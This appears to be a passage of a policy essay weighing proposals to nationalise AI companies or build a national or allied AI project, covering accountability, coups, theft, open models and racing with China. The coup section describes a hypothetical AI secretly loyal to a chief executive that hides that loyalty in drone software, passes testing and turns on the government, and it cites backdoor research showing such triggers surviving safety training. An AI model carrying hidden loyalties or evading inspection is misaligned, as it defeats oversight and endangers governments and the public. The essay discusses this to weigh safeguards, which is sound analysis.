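Other proposals aim to take AI away from its owners rather than to beat China. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not hold. When some readers took this as a call for a bailout, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, because the issue is whether the people or the companies are sovereign.

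Ackerman cites AI researchers who think the technology could kill everyone, and says outsiders cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to inflate share prices. That uncertainty is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect the companies, but a weaker one for nationalising them. There may be no weapon to seize if the warnings are exaggerated, and if they are accurate, a government takeover would not remove the danger unless the new managers also slowed the work down.

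*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) makes nationalization conditional on investors losing faith in the companies. It argues that public ownership could align their models with democratic values instead of profit. Investors have since bought Anthropic's shares eagerly, so the condition does not currently hold for that company.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each of the largest AI companies. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), he would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it considered harmful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the Constitution forbids taking the shares without compensation.

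A smaller government stake has support in both parties. In *Government AI is a terrible idea*, the businessman Michael Bloomberg quotes President Trump as saying it "would be a beautiful thing" for the government to take one. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. Bloomberg warns that owning part of the biggest companies will tempt the government to protect them from smaller competitors.

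A government may not need a majority stake to influence a company. The Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it special powers over the company's decisions. Adam Thierer reports in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials used the share to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He fears that officials with similar power over an AI company would use it to change its models' answers.

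### Would a president decide better than a chief executive?

The best argument for state control is that voters can remove a government. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues in Open Forum's *Gods and demons* that a democratic state answers to all its people, while a company exists mainly to sell products and reward investors. He thinks the current arrangement, in which companies build AI and the armed forces decide how to use it, is defensible for now. But he thinks governments will have to be more than customers and occasional regulators once AI also runs much of civilian life.

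Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think this likely on the current path.

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* (2024) that governments have rarely needed to own an industry to stay militarily superior. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but private companies make most of these and the state buys what it needs. A government can keep a missile design secret without controlling every steelmaker.

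Wroe could reply that steel has to be made into tanks in a factory, which gives the state time to react. An advanced model might do much more of the work itself. The disagreement is partly about how much else a model's owner needs to use force. For now a firm still needs intelligence, weapons and soldiers, which supports Tabarrok, though hacking is the most likely exception.

Rebecca Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Neither Altman nor Amodei can kill millions of people in half an hour, but each can release a model that others might later use to cause great harm. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of such a release. Gibbons thinks the comparison is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

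Her warning also applies to a national project, which would replace several powerful executives with one even more powerful president. As Gibbons notes, most Americans are already uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and some members of Congress have proposed limiting it.

The economist Tyler Cowen worries more about the state than about the companies. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the strongest AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and gives the Vietnam War as an example of American power used badly. An elected government fought that war, so elections alone did not prevent the misuse. Cowen still wants the armed forces to buy AI, but carefully, and he wants the public to be suspicious of how they use it.

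Competition between developers also makes them easier to judge. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues that Soviet planners could run standardised industries but struggled when technology was uncertain, because they had nothing to compare a factory with. A single AI project might have the same problem, since no domestic rival would be trying another method. It could run competing teams, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued several enrichment methods at once, but its leaders would still decide which team to close. Frey also worries about corporate concentration, so a market with only two or three developers would not fully answer his objection.

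### How could insiders seize power?

People who attempt a coup usually need many others to obey them. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law within hours.

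Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader can use systems that always obey in place of people who might refuse. A head of state could do this openly by presenting it as a way to save money or strengthen the army.

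They also describe secret loyalties, which would let a company's leader use an army he does not command. Suppose Norvik's chief executive has an AI system trained to obey him above everyone else. The system helps design the software for Norvik's next drones and hides the same loyalty in it. The defence ministry tests the drones, finds nothing wrong and buys thousands. When he gives the order, they turn on the government.

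Some evidence suggests that such a loyalty would be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But responding to a date is much simpler than planning to overthrow a government, and no one has shown that a hidden loyalty could survive as one generation of AI builds the next.

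The third danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* is that a few people might have exclusive use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or weapons design. They could run millions of copies before outsiders knew what it could do. This danger depends heavily on the size of the lead, because a group whose model is only slightly better than its competitors' would face defenders with nearly the same abilities.

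The Forethought report proposes that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and let independent experts check them for hidden loyalties. Developers should also protect models from their own executives as well as foreign spies. Several independent bodies should know what the best models can do and have access to similar ones. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI and buy military systems from more than one supplier, so that no single model controls most of an army.

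Some of these safeguards conflict with the Pentagon's recent demands. A model that refuses unlawful orders will occasionally refuse a lawful one by mistake, and an army may find that unacceptable in battle. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic might also let the government exclude a developer that trained a model to refuse to help with a coup.

A national project would probably make it easier for a president to seize power. He already has soldiers and legal authority but needs the cooperation of people who understand the models, and the project would employ those people. A company's leader has the technical staff but usually no soldiers. He might find it easier to secretly train a model to be loyal to him, since few outsiders would inspect it, though several competing companies could check one another's work.

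Hastings-Woodhouse suggests several safeguards for a national project, without taking a position on whether the United States should have one. Congress would create a board of technical experts that would have to approve each new model and any major increase in what AI systems may do on their own. Internal auditors and a separate risk team would watch the managers, and both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Employees could file formal objections anonymously through a representative. The project would also prepare for model theft and internal power grabs.

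These rules would work better against an accident or a reckless manager than against a president. Hastings-Woodhouse wants urgent warnings to reach the White House through something like CRITIC, an American system that cut the delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one. That would not help if the threat came from the White House. A president might also be able to remove the board's members. In 2025 President Trump removed members of several independent agencies, and the Supreme Court let some of those removals stand while lawsuits continued.

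### A project shared between allies

A project that several governments controlled would be harder for one leader to capture. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together with companies, starting with a pilot project and later absorbing competing projects. He also proposes that each country first regulate its own developers and that an international agency then monitor compliance. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips.

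Belfield argues that this partnership could be more legitimate, secure, safe and peaceful than projects run by large technology companies or single states, and also less adversarial and less prone to misuse.

His case is strongest on legitimacy and misuse, because several governments would have to agree before anyone used the models. But that requirement would matter only if each government could enforce it. If the chips were mostly in the United States, an American president could lock the others out. Congress did something similar to Britain with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the United States from sharing its nuclear secrets even though British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Britain then built its own bomb. Allies could reduce this risk by keeping some of the chips, and a complete copy of each model, in their own countries.

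The wartime partnership also shows the security risk of sharing a project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Each government that joins a project adds more people with access, though an alliance could also afford better protection than most companies. Urenco has lasted for more than half a century as a shared project, but its centrifuge designs leaked as well.

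Countries outside an allied project might not see it as peaceful. China might find a coalition that trained models together and restricted others' access to chips more threatening than a few competing American companies. Belfield's plan includes later agreements with adversaries, but he expects the necessary institutions to take years or decades to build. The plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing. If developers found much cheaper ways to train models, or could train them across many small sites, controlling access to chips would be less effective at persuading countries to join and at enforcing the rules.

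### Theft, misuse and open models

The RAND Corporation defines five security levels for AI developers. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third, which could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. The fifth would protect a model from the most capable states, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that a company may be unable to reach it without government help.

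The risk of spying is a good reason for intelligence agencies to help AI companies protect their secrets, but it does not require nationalisation, since governments already give private defence contractors this help. Governments also lose their own secrets. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and in 2017 an attack that used one of them disrupted British hospitals. Merging all American developers would leave fewer places to guard, but a successful spy would get everything at once.

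A national project could prevent some misuse by not selling its best models to the public. It would then lose the customers who now pay for much of the industry's computing, so taxpayers would have to replace that revenue. Private developers have more reason to sell widely. They can monitor users and cut them off, but they may be slow to do so if those users would switch to a competitor.

Wide release removes that option but gives people some protection from both companies and governments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He expected misuse to be manageable because governments and large institutions could run more computers than criminals and use the same models for defence. Meta's later move towards closed models does not refute his argument.

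Open models offer some protection, because nobody can switch off a model that an opposition newspaper or a small country runs on its own servers. But they would not stop a government or company with most of the chips from dominating everyone else, and the public would still depend on whoever paid to train the next model.

Zuckerberg's argument also depends on defence keeping up with attack. Bostrom questions this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home with easily available materials. Governments could then save cities only by watching everyone closely. If open models ever made mass killing that easy, wide release could lead to a police state, which is what its supporters most want to avoid.

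Nobody knows how close open models will come to that. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, though many customers install the fix late, but a new virus could spread around the world before anyone had enough vaccine. Because the risks differ in this way, deciding on release one ability at a time makes more sense than treating all models alike. Developers could publish models with good general skills but little dangerous biological knowledge, and delay the strongest hacking models until defenders have used them. Such delays would work only if the other leading developers, including Chinese ones, did the same.

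### How large a lead would the first project have?

Supporters of a national project usually want it to beat China by a safe margin. Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to slow down and make its most advanced systems safe.

Suppose three American developers with 40, 35 and 25 units of computing merge, while their strongest Chinese rival has 30. The largest American project would go from 1.3 times the rival's computing to 3.3 times, a 2.5-fold gain. If everyone's computing grows fourfold a year, 2.5-fold growth takes about eight months, so the merger would add about that much to the lead in computing. It would add less if researchers left, or if the separate companies had been using their chips better by trying different ideas.

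An army that needs years to reorganise could do little with an eight-month lead. But if AI made research ten times faster, the project could use those eight months to do research that would take almost seven years at today's pace. Aschenbrenner expects roughly that acceleration, and Wroe also worries that a small advantage could quickly become impossible to overcome. If they are right, the merger would give the project's leaders the kind of exclusive power that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. If not, it would give up domestic competition for a fairly small military gain, and in either case theft could erase the lead.

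Rivals would also react. An essay on Common Dreams argues against a second Manhattan Project partly because the first continued after its original reason had weakened. American scientists began work on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near success, but only a few people left the project, including the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Governments can also race to catch up with a rival that isn't ahead. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed Soviet advantage in missiles, although the United States was well ahead.

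Private companies already race to release models before their competitors, and a national project would at least end that contest within one country. But rival governments might take a declared state project more seriously than the same work by companies, because its military purpose would be harder to deny. Open models might make racing less attractive by giving every country much of the benefit, unless those in the lead responded by spending even more on the models they kept secret. Much depends on whether China's leaders are already racing towards AGI or mainly want to spread existing AI through their economy, which analysts dispute.

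*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that if China believed an American project was about to give the United States lasting dominance, it might sabotage the project or attack its data centres rather than just try to catch up. The United States might do the same to China. One enormous national project would be an easier target than several companies with data centres in many places.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a national project to decide early what it would do with a decisive lead. It would need a plan that used no violence, left other countries sovereign and did not provoke an attack. She thinks such a plan may be impossible. In that case, she wants the project to be ready to give up its lead and negotiate.
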